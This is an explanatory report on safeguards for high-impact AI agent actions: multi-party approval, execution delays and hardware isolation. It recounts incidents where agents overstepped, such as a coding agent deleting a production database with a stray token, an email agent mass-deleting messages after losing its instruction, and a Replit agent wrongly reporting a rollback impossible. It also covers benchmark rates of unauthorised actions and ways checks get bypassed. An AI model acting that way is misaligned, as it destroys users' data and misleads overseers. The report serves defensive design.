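# Threshold approval, execution delays and hardware isolation for high-impact AI actions

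## How an AI's decision becomes an effect, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. Agents run commands, send messages, move money and can operate machinery. Most of what they do is harmless or easy to fix. A high-impact action is one that, if wrong, would cause large harm that is hard or impossible to repair. Engineers can place three safeguards between the decision to take such an action and its effect. Threshold approval lets the action proceed only when at least k of n named approvers have agreed to it. An execution delay is a compulsory wait between authorisation and effect, during which someone can cancel the action. Hardware isolation means that the equipment carrying out the action is controlled by physical devices that the AI's computer cannot write to or bypass.

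### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked on everything else in the account too. The deletion took nine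 seconds and appeared to erase the backups as well, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data that weekend. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the repair took 30 minutes after they made contact. The outage lasted much longer. Crane had posted a public alert to Cooper within ten minutes and was still waiting for a definite answer more than 30 hours later.

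Railway's own account agrees on the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, treated it like a request from any customer's script. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour window now applies to the API as well. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

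The gap was already known, and people could lose data through it without an AI. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same API call on the wrong volume and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that the API bypassed it.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Railway's authentication guide partly supports both. It lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one environment within one project. A project token for the staging environment would have kept the agent out of the live one. But these tokens restrict where an agent can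 act, not which operations it can perform, and the guide lists no token that can only change domains.

### From output to effect

A language model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it in a format that the program around the model can recognise. Developers call this program the harness, and it runs the call. If the call goes to an outside service, it carries a credential, which the service checks before passing the command to an actuator. An actuator is whatever turns a command into an effect, such as a valve, a motor, a payment system or, at Railway, a deletion service. The enforcement point is the component that holds the power to act and rejects any command that fails its checks.

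| Stage | At PocketOS | What can stop the action here |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model wrote a command to delete a volume | Training and instructions, which only lower the odds |
| Tool call | Cursor ran the command | A confirmation step in the harness |
| Credential | A token made for domain changes, valid across the account | A narrower token, or no token within reach |
| Enforcement point | Railway's API checked the token and accepted the command | Threshold approval |
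| Interval before execution | None through the API, 48 hours through the dashboard | Execution delay |
| Actuator | The deletion service removed the volume | Hardware isolation |

Railway had an enforcement point, and it worked as designed. It checked that the token was genuine and covered the volume, but not whether anybody wanted the volume deleted. Threshold approval adds that check by requiring several people to agree before the enforcement point allows the action. A delay leaves time to correct the decision if that check gives the wrong answer. Hardware isolation ensures that the only route to the actuator runs through the enforcement point, but does not evaluate the action itself.

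Railway had already built a delay, but the trouble was that it covered only one of two routes to the same deletion service. A safeguard of this kind belongs after the point where all the routes join. The same problem can arise with one of the remedies Abdelwahab recommends, a dedicated connection for AI tools with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of operations, which he says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That may be true of an agent that uses the connection, but one that can run commands on a developer's machine where an account token is stored in a file can use that token instead.

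Fortune (2025) reported that after Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, the company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, so that work on one would not reach the other.

An enforcement point's safety also depends on what it does when information is missing. In an earlier post on Railway's delayed deletion, Abdelwahab describes a function that schedules a deletion for later if it has the details it needs, such as which user asked, but deletes immediately if those details are missing. Safety engineers instead want a system that fails closed, meaning it refuses the action whenever a check is missing, broken or unclear.

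### Why an instruction is not an enforcement point

PocketOS had given its agent written rules. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent quoted one that forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. Crane treats this as a clear breach. The rule does not literally cover storage volumes, though any human employee would have seen that it applied even more strongly to a database than to code. Either way, Crane is right to conclude that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The model reads it along with everything else, and nothing later checks the resulting command against it.

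An instruction can also drop out of the text the model reads. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that runs on the user's own computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that on her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of messages. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* explains that when a session nears the limit on how much text the model can read at once, the software compacts it by replacing the older conversation with a summary and keeping the recent messages whole. According to Yue, her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

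Her commands to stop the agent had the same weakness. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions repeated commands to stop, none of which worked. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes there. This worked because killing a process does not depend on the model reading anything. The agent later wrote that it had saved her rule to memory as a hard rule, which means it had stored another piece of text.

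OpenClaw's security documentation calls guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and says that hard enforcement comes from limits on tools, approvals for commands, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running risky code. The same page says that the software runs commands on its host computer without asking for approval by default, which its developers chose for convenience.

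Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how often instructions fail, which two incidents cannot show. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and built 286 tasks from them, each with a list of actions the user had not authorised. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The researchers deliberately left out access controls that would block the forbidden actions, so only the agent's own conduct could prevent them. Every task could be completed using permitted actions.

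Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The best of the 24 combinations did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tedious approved procedure (23.5%), than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A filter that detects only attacks would therefore miss the more common problem.

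Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised seems too strong. Every task is based on a known failure and includes a pressure chosen to provoke one, so the figure measures how well instructions hold under pressure, and everyday work may involve less of it. Many of the oversteps were also trivial, and over a third of the tasks involved no direct harm. However, the study may have missed some oversteps, because it counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list and cut runs off at five minutes or 35 turns, too short for the long sessions in which Yue's instruction vanished. *SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark, reports a very similar rate of 19.51% on harmless coding requests, but it was also designed to find scenarios that provoke the behaviour.

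Instructions do affect what an agent does, sometimes greatly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of cases with the statement and 17.1% without it. In Yue's case, compaction accidentally made roughly the same change by removing an instruction.

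Asking the user first also seems to help. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. They caution against reading this as cause and effect, partly because their user was a simulation that answered whenever the agent asked and refused every forbidden proposal. Evidence on whether the harness matters is mixed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, agents took substantially more unrequested actions in products that let them run freely than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. But the three harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested, including OpenHands, differed by less than two percentage points.

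Better models may reduce the problem. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in a business setting establish that they have permission before they act. Agents looked something up first in more than 99% of runs. Yet in 32.8% of the runs where they lacked permission, they did harm, which here includes opening protected records, before they had seen enough to know whether they were allowed to act. The rate was lower for two of the strongest models, at 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be good enough for sorting newsletters, but it is a poor basis for giving an agent sole control over a company's records. An instruction changes how often an agent issues a wrong command, but it can't stop the command once the agent has issued it.

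### What can be undone

How much protection an action needs depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong. An effect is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state. For example, a customer who deletes a volume at Railway today can recover it intact by cancelling the deletion within 48 hours. An effect is compensable if the earlier state cannot be restored but a further action can make good the loss. After PocketOS restored an old backup, its payment processor kept charging newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored data, and a refund would compensate them. An effect is irreversible if it can be neither reversed nor compensated. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with permission to consult a programming forum posted its user's sensitive code there, and deleting the post would not undo the disclosure to anyone who had read it. Some scales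 divide these categories further, into as many as five classes.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the surrounding system as well as the action itself. In April 2026, Railway's dashboard allowed a volume deletion to be reversed, but its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* said the same deletion through the API would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway did recover PocketOS's data, so even that was uncertain. Storing the backups in the volume they protected also created the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Recovering the data did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

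Agents are unreliable judges of what an action will affect and whether it can be undone. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback would not work, but the user then recovered the data by hand. The PocketOS agent made the more dangerous mistake of underestimating an action's effects. It later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. People who know the system therefore have to classify an action before the agent asks to take it.

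### Judging a safeguard

Safeguards can be compared on three measures. False approval means letting a harmful action through, as Railway's API did. False refusal means blocking or stalling an action that should have gone ahead. Responsiveness is how quickly a system can take a correct action when it is needed.

The first two pull against each other, and a little arithmetic shows why the stakes decide the balance. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, a the share of harmful requests that get through, and r the share of good requests that get blocked. If a harmful action costs L and a blocked good one costs C, the expected cost per request is

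h × a × L + (1 − h) × r × C.

As an invented example, suppose one deletion request in 10,000 is a mistake, and a safeguard catches 90% of the mistakes but also blocks 5% of good requests, at a cost of $50 each. If a mistaken deletion costs $1 million, the safeguard saves about $90 per request and costs $2.50. If a mistaken deletion costs $1,000, it saves nine cents and still costs $2.50. The safeguard is worth its cost only when mistakes are expensive enough, which is the reason for keeping heavy safeguards for high-impact actions.

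Responsiveness matters because C tends to grow with time. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay is a small example. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted a service wanted to install a fresh copy. During the delay, the old volume still counted against the customer's storage allowance and blocked the new one. According to the reply, customers could not force the deletion. An emergency override, a recorded procedure for acting without the usual approval or wait, would have solved this customer's problem. It would also have let an agent with the right token bypass the delay, unless the override required something the agent could not supply.

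## Requiring several people to approve an action

Rules that stop one person from acting alone are much older than AI agents. The best-known example governs nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule*, a short primer on American practice, gives the US Air Force's stated aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. The equipment in missile silos helps enforce this by requiring two keys for a launch, with the locks too far apart for one person to turn both within a short time.

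The second person judges the work as well as witnessing it. The US Air Force requires both members of a team to know the task's safety requirements and to be able to spot an incorrect act promptly. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also calls for technical knowledge and for each person to be positioned where they can see a mistake. The Air Force treats it as a violation if someone alone in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't.

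### The case for applying the rule to AI

Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, adapts the rule for AI agents. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It is an individual proposal, not a standard, and Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the system it extends. The draft is valuable because Schrock lists every check that an enforcement point would make and is frank about what those checks can't show.

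Agents now hold credentials that let them release payments or delete databases, which makes each agent a single point of failure. Its training may have gone wrong, or an attacker may have planted instructions in something it reads. If the enforcement point requires signatures from two people, neither problem is enough to cause the action, and neither is one stolen key or one employee acting under threat. An organisation can then give an agent real work without fully trusting any one party.

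Ordinary access controls leave this gap open because they authorise sessions and ranges of operations, not individual actions. Schrock (2026) points this out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, the draft on which EP-QUORUM builds. If a fraudster's email tricks an employee into changing a supplier's bank details, the controls allow the change because it happens inside a valid session. The PocketOS deletion got past Railway's check in the same way. Where companies ask a person to approve a change, Schrock adds, the approval is typically a click, stored in a database that the operator of the approval system controls.

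### How EP-QUORUM works

In Schrock's running example, an agent requests a payment of $2.4 million. The request is a structured record that gives the type of action, the system it affects, the amount, a code for the recipient's account and the agent's identity. Software computes a hash of this record, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record. Each approver signs a statement containing the hash, so a signature for one payment can't be used to approve another.

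The statement also contains a hash of the approval policy, the name of the service that should receive it, an expiry time and a random code for this attempt. The code has to come from the receiving service or something that service trusts. Without the code, somebody could combine one approver's signature from Monday with another's from Thursday, given for a separate request to make the same payment, and present them as a joint decision.

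Approvers sign on their own devices. In the recommended version, the private key stays inside a phone, computer or security key and works only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The company running the approval service never holds the key, so it can't sign on anyone's behalf. This is more secure than a token in a file, which is all the PocketOS agent needed. Schrock also permits keys kept in ordinary software, which provide less assurance. An agent running on the approver's computer might be able to access them.

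The signing app has to generate the description shown to the approver from the same record it hashes, not from a separately supplied summary. The agent may add up to 280 characters explaining its request. The signature covers this text too, but only as the agent's claim.

A policy specifies the eligible approvers and their roles, the number required, and a time window, which is 15 minutes by default. In Schrock's example, the approvers are a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general, and all three must sign. The enforcement point then runs a series of checks and blocks the action if any check fails.

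| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | A forged approval |
| Every signature covers this action's hash | Reuse of an approval for something else |
| Every signer is on the roster in the stated role | Approval by a real employee with no authority over this action |
| The signers are different people, and none is the initiator | One person filling two places, or an agent approving itself |
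| The keys are different | One device enrolled under two names |
| At least k people have signed | Action on a partial set of approvals |
| All signatures fall within the window | A long search for one more approver to compromise |

A malformed policy or an unreadable record also counts as a failure, so the gate fails closed. The service that collects the signatures runs most of these checks as each signature arrives, which keeps bad signatures out of the file. The enforcement point must then run all the checks again rather than trust the collecting service. It must also get the policy independently, because otherwise an attacker could send one signature along with a policy that requires only one.

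At PocketOS, this would have meant putting the checks in Railway's API rather than in Cursor. Even then, the approvers would have needed to know which volume was live, and they could not have learned that from an unfamiliar volume number, however accurately it was displayed.

The rule against approving one's own request does not clearly exclude the person who gave the agent its task, because the initiator is usually the agent. An organisation that wants to exclude that person would have to do so through the roster.

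An approver can also sign a refusal, and a denied authorisation can never become an approved one. Schrock is less clear about what happens when two people in a 2-of-3 quorum approve and the third refuses. The base draft's sequence of states suggests that a refusal ends the attempt, but EP-QUORUM describes a refusal as adverse evidence that the receiving service can weigh, and none of the gate's checks covers refusals. Anyone adopting the scheme would need to settle whether one approver can block an action that the other two have approved. They would also need a rule about repeat requests, because a denial applies only to one attempt and nothing in the sequence of states prevents the agent from starting another for the same action.

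### Proving who signed first

Some organisations want approvals in a fixed order, so that the inspector general signs only after the official has. Earlier revisions of EP-QUORUM claimed to prove the order of signing but did not. Each approver's statement contained a hash of the previous approver's statement, but a statement exists before anybody signs it, so someone could prepare all three in advance, collect the signatures in reverse, present them in roster order and pass the check.

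The September 2026 revision requires each approver after the first to sign a hash of the previous approval, including its signature. Nobody can compute that hash until the earlier signature exists. Older approval chains fail the new check even if relabelled, so proving the order of approvals requires new signatures.

The repair proves that one signature depended on another. It does not prove that the inspector general looked at the official's decision before agreeing, or when either person signed, because the times in the records are only what the software wrote. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new method. Three programs in different languages apply the checks and give the same results on the test cases, but they come from one team and share one repository, so all three could contain the same misunderstanding.

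### What the signatures leave open

A valid quorum shows that k different enrolled keys signed the same action under the right policy. It can't show that the approvers were honest, since k people can collude or an attacker can coerce them all. Schrock says implementers must not call a quorum collusion-proof. Even with collusion or coercion, a quorum provides a signed record of who approved, which may deter some people and helps investigators.

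Different keys don't guarantee different people either. Whoever controls the directory that links keys to names can add a key of their own under a real approver's name, which Schrock calls "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The base draft therefore requires the organisation to sign the directory with its own key. If the company running the approval service maintains the directory, an administrator at the organisation or a group of existing approvers must sign every new entry.

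The hardest problem is ensuring that approvers sign the action they see on the screen. The app is supposed to show the true action, but a compromised device can display one action and sign another, the kind of deception behind the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A malicious collecting service could also show different approvers different versions of the request. An optional part of the base draft lets a service require evidence of what the app presented, but this does not prove that the text appeared on the screen or that anyone understood it.

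Adding signers may make inattention worse, because responsibility is spread across the group and nobody feels decisive. Schrock advises using quorums only for rare, high-consequence actions and recording how long each approver took to sign a request after opening it. An approval given two seconds after opening is evidence of rubber-stamping. However, these times come from the service that collects the approvals, so they are only as trustworthy as that service.

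### Splitting a key is not the same as approving

Cryptographers use "threshold" for a different technique, in which several parties hold pieces of a secret key. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

For k = 2, the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three people each receive the line's height at one point: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two of these points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at the secret, 7. A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can meet the axis at any height. For larger k, the method uses a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime number,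 because with ordinary whole numbers a share would leak some information about the secret.

Shamir's method protects a stored key well, but it is a poor way to control individual actions. Once two people have combined their shares, the whole key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can use the key alone and repeatedly. Threshold signatures avoid this because each device uses its share to compute part of a signature, and k parts combine into a complete signature without anyone rebuilding the key. Each signature covers one message, so it can be tied to one action.

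Both techniques show that enough shares were used, but not that anyone reviewed the action, because a share is just a number and can be stored on a server that signs whatever it receives. Schrock makes this point about rebuilding a key from shares, and forbids implementers from calling that EP-QUORUM approval. In many threshold signature schemes, the finished signature also looks the same whichever shareholders contributed, so an auditor could not tell from it whom to question.

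EP-QUORUM gives stronger evidence that a person made the decision, because it ties each signature to a named role and requires someone to unlock a device, but it does not prove it. The methods can also work together. A payment company could split its signing key into shares on several machines, to protect it from theft, and program each machine to use its share only after receiving signed approvals from people.

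### How many approvers

Suppose each of n approvers would approve a bad action with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that one particular group of i people approve while everyone else refuses is q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i). There are C(n, i) such groups, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The action passes if k or more people approve, so

P(bad action passes) = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i).

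Availability, the chance that a good action goes ahead, has the same form. Let p be the chance that an approver is reachable in time, and assume that anyone reachable approves a good action. Then

P(good action proceeds) = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).

Suppose each person independently approves a bad action with probability q = 0.05 and a good one with probability p = 0.9. Under a 2-of-2 rule both people have to approve, so a bad action passes with probability 0.05² = 0.25% and a good one with probability 0.9² = 81%. A 2-of-3 rule is met if exactly two people approve or all three do, so a bad action passes with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73% and a good one with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%.

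Adding a third person nearly triples the rate of false approval, because three pairs of people could make the same mistake instead of one. But it also cuts the share of good actions that stall from 19% to 2.8%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The table below uses the invented example from earlier, with one harmful request in 10,000 and a cost of $50 for each good request blocked. It adds $5 each time someone reads a request and assumes that everyone on the panel reads every request.

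| Rule | Bad action passes | Good action proceeds | Expected cost per request if a bad action costs $1 million | Expected cost per request if a bad action costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 90% | $15 | $510 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% | $20 | $44 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 97.2% | $17 | $89 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% | $26 | $37 |

Without approval, the expected cost per request would be $100 in the $1 million case and $10,000 in the $100 million case. In the $1 million case, most of the benefit comes from the first approver and additional approvers cost more than they save, while in the $100 million case the larger panel saves more than it costs. A 3-of-5 rule is both safer and more available than a 2-of-2 rule, so the real limit on panel size is how much attention people can give.

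Details of the scheme can change these figures substantially. If any refusal is final and all three members of a 2-of-3 panel respond before the action runs, a bad action passes only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.0125% of the time. But one overcautious or hostile approver can then block everything. In EP-QUORUM, an ordered 2-of-3 quorum has to start with the first two people on the roster, so the third can't replace an absent colleague and availability drops back to 81%. If an agent could try 20 times and each attempt were independent, a bad action with a 0.73% chance of passing each time would get through at least once about 14% of the time.

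The weakest assumption is that approvers make mistakes independently. They often see the same description in the same app, and may have had the same training. Suppose that something misleads every approver for 1% of bad requests, and that the formula holds for the other 99%. The false approval rate for 2-of-2 rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and adding approvers cannot bring it below 1%. At that point, having approvers check the action through different systems would help more than adding approvers who use the same one. The 5% is also only an illustration, and measured detection rates for human reviewers may be very different.

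### Different thresholds for loosening and tightening

A system can require more approvals to loosen restrictions than to tighten them. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for confining powerful AI models, partly through specially designed hardware. The system has six levels of isolation, from normal operation under supervision to the physical destruction of the machines. Five of the seven administrators who control the level must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. The supervising software can tighten them by itself but can never loosen them.

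The unequal votes create a bias towards safety and also guard against a model that has manipulated some of the administrators. A model that had won over four of the seven could not get its restrictions loosened, because that takes five votes. Those four also could not block tighter restrictions, because the other three could still impose them. The model would need a fifth administrator for either purpose, because the thresholds of five and three add up to eight, one more than the number of administrators. Simple majorities of four in both directions also add up to eight, but a model would then need to corrupt only four people.

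If each of seven administrators is independently reachable 90% of the time, at least five are available 97.4% of the time and at least three are available 99.98% of the time. The slightly lower availability of five matters little for decisions to give a model more freedom, but an emergency restriction may not be able to wait.

The drawback is that three mistaken or corrupt administrators can shut the model down. This is tolerable if a shutdown does little harm and is easy to reverse, but Mickens and colleagues apply the same threshold to every tighter level, including those that damage the cables or destroy the equipment by fire or flooding, which are themselves high-impact actions. It would make more sense to let three people disconnect the model and require more people to approve destroying the equipment. Even disconnection could do harm if the model were running industrial equipment. The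 paper reports no trial of the voting rule.

### The EU's rule for biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). According to paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

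The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, the start date set by the Digital Omnibus, the amending law published on EUR-Lex. Systems on the market or in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Like the nuclear rule, Article 14(5) requires two people who are able to judge what they are looking at, but it requires less independence than EP-QUORUM does. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and both may come from the same organisation. It also suggests that automatic logs of their separate checks could be sufficient. Article 12(3) (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) requires the logs to identify the people involved. An auditor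 could therefore see who confirmed a match, but might not know whether the second person examined the images or just agreed with the first. If the second person usually just agrees, the false approval rate stays close to that of a single reviewer.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second check in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a false match that leads to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

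## Holding an action for a set time before it takes effect

An execution delay gives people time to cancel an irreversible action after it has been approved. This helps if the approvers misread the request, or if the second approver just agreed with the first. PocketOS knew by the next morning that something was badly wrong, which would have been early enough to cancel the deletion if the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard had applied to it.

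A delay also gives people more flexibility about when they review an action. An approver has to be reachable and thinking clearly when the request arrives, but someone with the power to cancel can look at any time before the deadline. They may also hear about a problem from people who would never be approvers. OpenZeppelin, whose code many blockchain projects use to impose delays, says that a delay lets users who disagree with a planned change leave the system or try to persuade someone who can cancel it. Delays help against theft and coercion too. An employee who approves a payment under threat can report it once they are safe, and a two-day delay gives others time to notice that a thief has used a stolen key. These protections depend on someone noticing the problem in time, and whether people do is an empirical question.

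### The cycle of a time lock

Some of the most exact specifications of a delay come from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Programs called smart contracts run on them and can control large sums of money. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a smart contract for the Sui blockchain in which every operation moves through a fixed set of states. Suppose a company applied the same rules to deleting databases, with a minimum delay of 48 hours and then 24 hours to carry out the deletion. Its agent proposes a deletion at 9 a.m. on Monday.

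| State | When | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unset | Before Monday 9 a.m. | A proposer can schedule the deletion |
| Waiting | Monday 9 a.m. to Wednesday 9 a.m. | Cancellers can cancel it, but nobody can execute it |
| Ready | Wednesday 9 a.m. to Thursday 9 a.m. | An executor can execute it, and cancellers can still cancel it |
| Expired | From Thursday 9 a.m. | Nobody can execute it, but cancellers can clear it away |
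| Done | After execution | Nobody can execute it again |

An action cannot be changed once it is scheduled. The contract stores the action's details where anyone can inspect them and computes an identifier by hashing them together with the type of action and the identity of the timelock. When the wait ends, the executor supplies only the identifier and the contract releases the stored details, so nobody can queue the deletion of a test volume and then execute the deletion of a live one. The contract also sets both deadlines at scheduling, so a later change to the standard delay does not affect operations already in the queue.

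Proposing, cancelling, executing and administering are separate roles, and an agent might be allowed only to propose. Pending operations need an expiry date because circumstances change. In OpenZeppelin's implementation of these delays for Solidity, the main programming language of the Ethereum blockchain, operations never expire. Under that rule, a forgotten deletion could run a year later on a database that had since become important.

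The contract resets a cancelled operation to unset instead of recording it as cancelled. The proposer can then schedule it again, and the cancellers have to notice and cancel it every time.

An attacker might try to shorten the delay first. The contract allows that only through another scheduled operation, which must wait out the existing delay. Cutting the delay from 48 hours to zero therefore takes 48 hours, the same as scheduling the harmful action directly. The attacker saves no time, but anyone watching sees a change of settings, which is less alarming than a large payment. Cancellers should treat a proposal to shorten the delay as seriously as the worst action it would allow.

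OpenZeppelin also warns about programs that don't check which timelock an operation came from. Someone with the right roles could create a second timelock with no delay and send the action through it. Railway had a similar problem because it applied a delay on only one of two routes.

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, puts a time lock at the end of a longer process. According to its documentation, a proposed change gets two days of review and three days of voting. If it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes, it waits two more days in the time lock, so every change takes at least a week. Anyone can queue or execute a proposal that has passed. The proposer can cancel it at any time before execution, but other people can do so only if the proposer's voting weight has fallen below the level required for making proposals. Most users therefore can't stop a change at that stage just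 because they think it's a mistake, but they can use the last two days to withdraw their money.

A week is too long to wait when someone has found a flaw that thieves could exploit. Compound therefore has a guardian who can immediately suspend certain functions, such as borrowing and transfers, but can't stop customers from withdrawing money or repaying loans. OpenZeppelin (2019) recorded in an audit that Compound had removed the guardian's power to lift a suspension, so that only the system's administrator could do it. Since the timelock is the administrator, a suspension can start immediately but lifting it has to wait. Guillotine's voting rule similarly requires more votes to loosen restrictions than to tighten them.

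### Who can shorten the wait

How much protection a delay gives depends on what keeps the time and who controls it.

| What enforces the wait | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Software scheduler | An administrator, or an agent that has found an administrator's credentials |
| Blockchain contract | Anyone with the power to replace the contract or go around it |
| Hardware module with a trusted clock | Anyone who can reset the clock or install new firmware |
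| Mechanical vault lock | The person who sets it, before the door closes, or a burglar with a drill |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone with a faster processor, or a creator who kept the secret factors |

A software scheduler is the cheapest way to delay an action and the easiest to defeat. It usually stores the execution time in a database, where anyone with edit access can change it. A bug can also remove the delay, as in the Railway function that deleted immediately when it lacked certain details.

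A blockchain contract is harder to tamper with because no single computer runs it. Compound's timelock, for example, has a two-day minimum written into its code. But a contract can only enforce a delay on things the blockchain controls, such as digital money. If a hosting company used one to schedule database deletions, the company's own servers would still do the deleting, and an administrator could delete a database without waiting for the contract.

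A tamper-resistant hardware module can hold a signing key and withhold the signature until its own clock reaches the set time. Taking over the AI's computer would not shorten that wait. But if the module gets the time from a network, an attacker who can falsify that time can end the wait early.

Bank vaults enforce this kind of delay with a mechanical time lock. Staff wind the lock's clocks for a chosen number of hours before closing the door, and the bolt will not move until a clock runs down, even for someone who knows the combination, so threatening the manager overnight would not get the vault open. Makers commonly fit more than one clock and let any of them release the bolt, because a single clock that stopped would lock the bank out, but this also means that one fast clock opens the vault early.

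Time-lock puzzles replace the clock with a long calculation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. They needed a calculation that can't be divided among computers. A short key that takes one computer a month to guess would not work, because a thousand computers could share the guessing.

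The sender chooses two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n, along with a starting number a and a number of steps t. The sender then hides the key to the message by adding to it the number

b = a^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To find b, a reader starts with a and squares it t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers hardly help. The sender has a shortcut. Anyone who knows p and q can calculate φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by φ(n), and get the same answer in far fewer steps. Finding φ(n) without p and q is as hard as factoring n.

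In a toy example, p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77 and φ(n) = 60, with a = 2 and t = 10. The sender calculates 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so b = 2^4 = 16. The reader has to square ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. These values repeat every four squarings, so the reader could work out the answer early, but with large, well-chosen numbers the sequence takes far too long to repeat for this shortcut to help.

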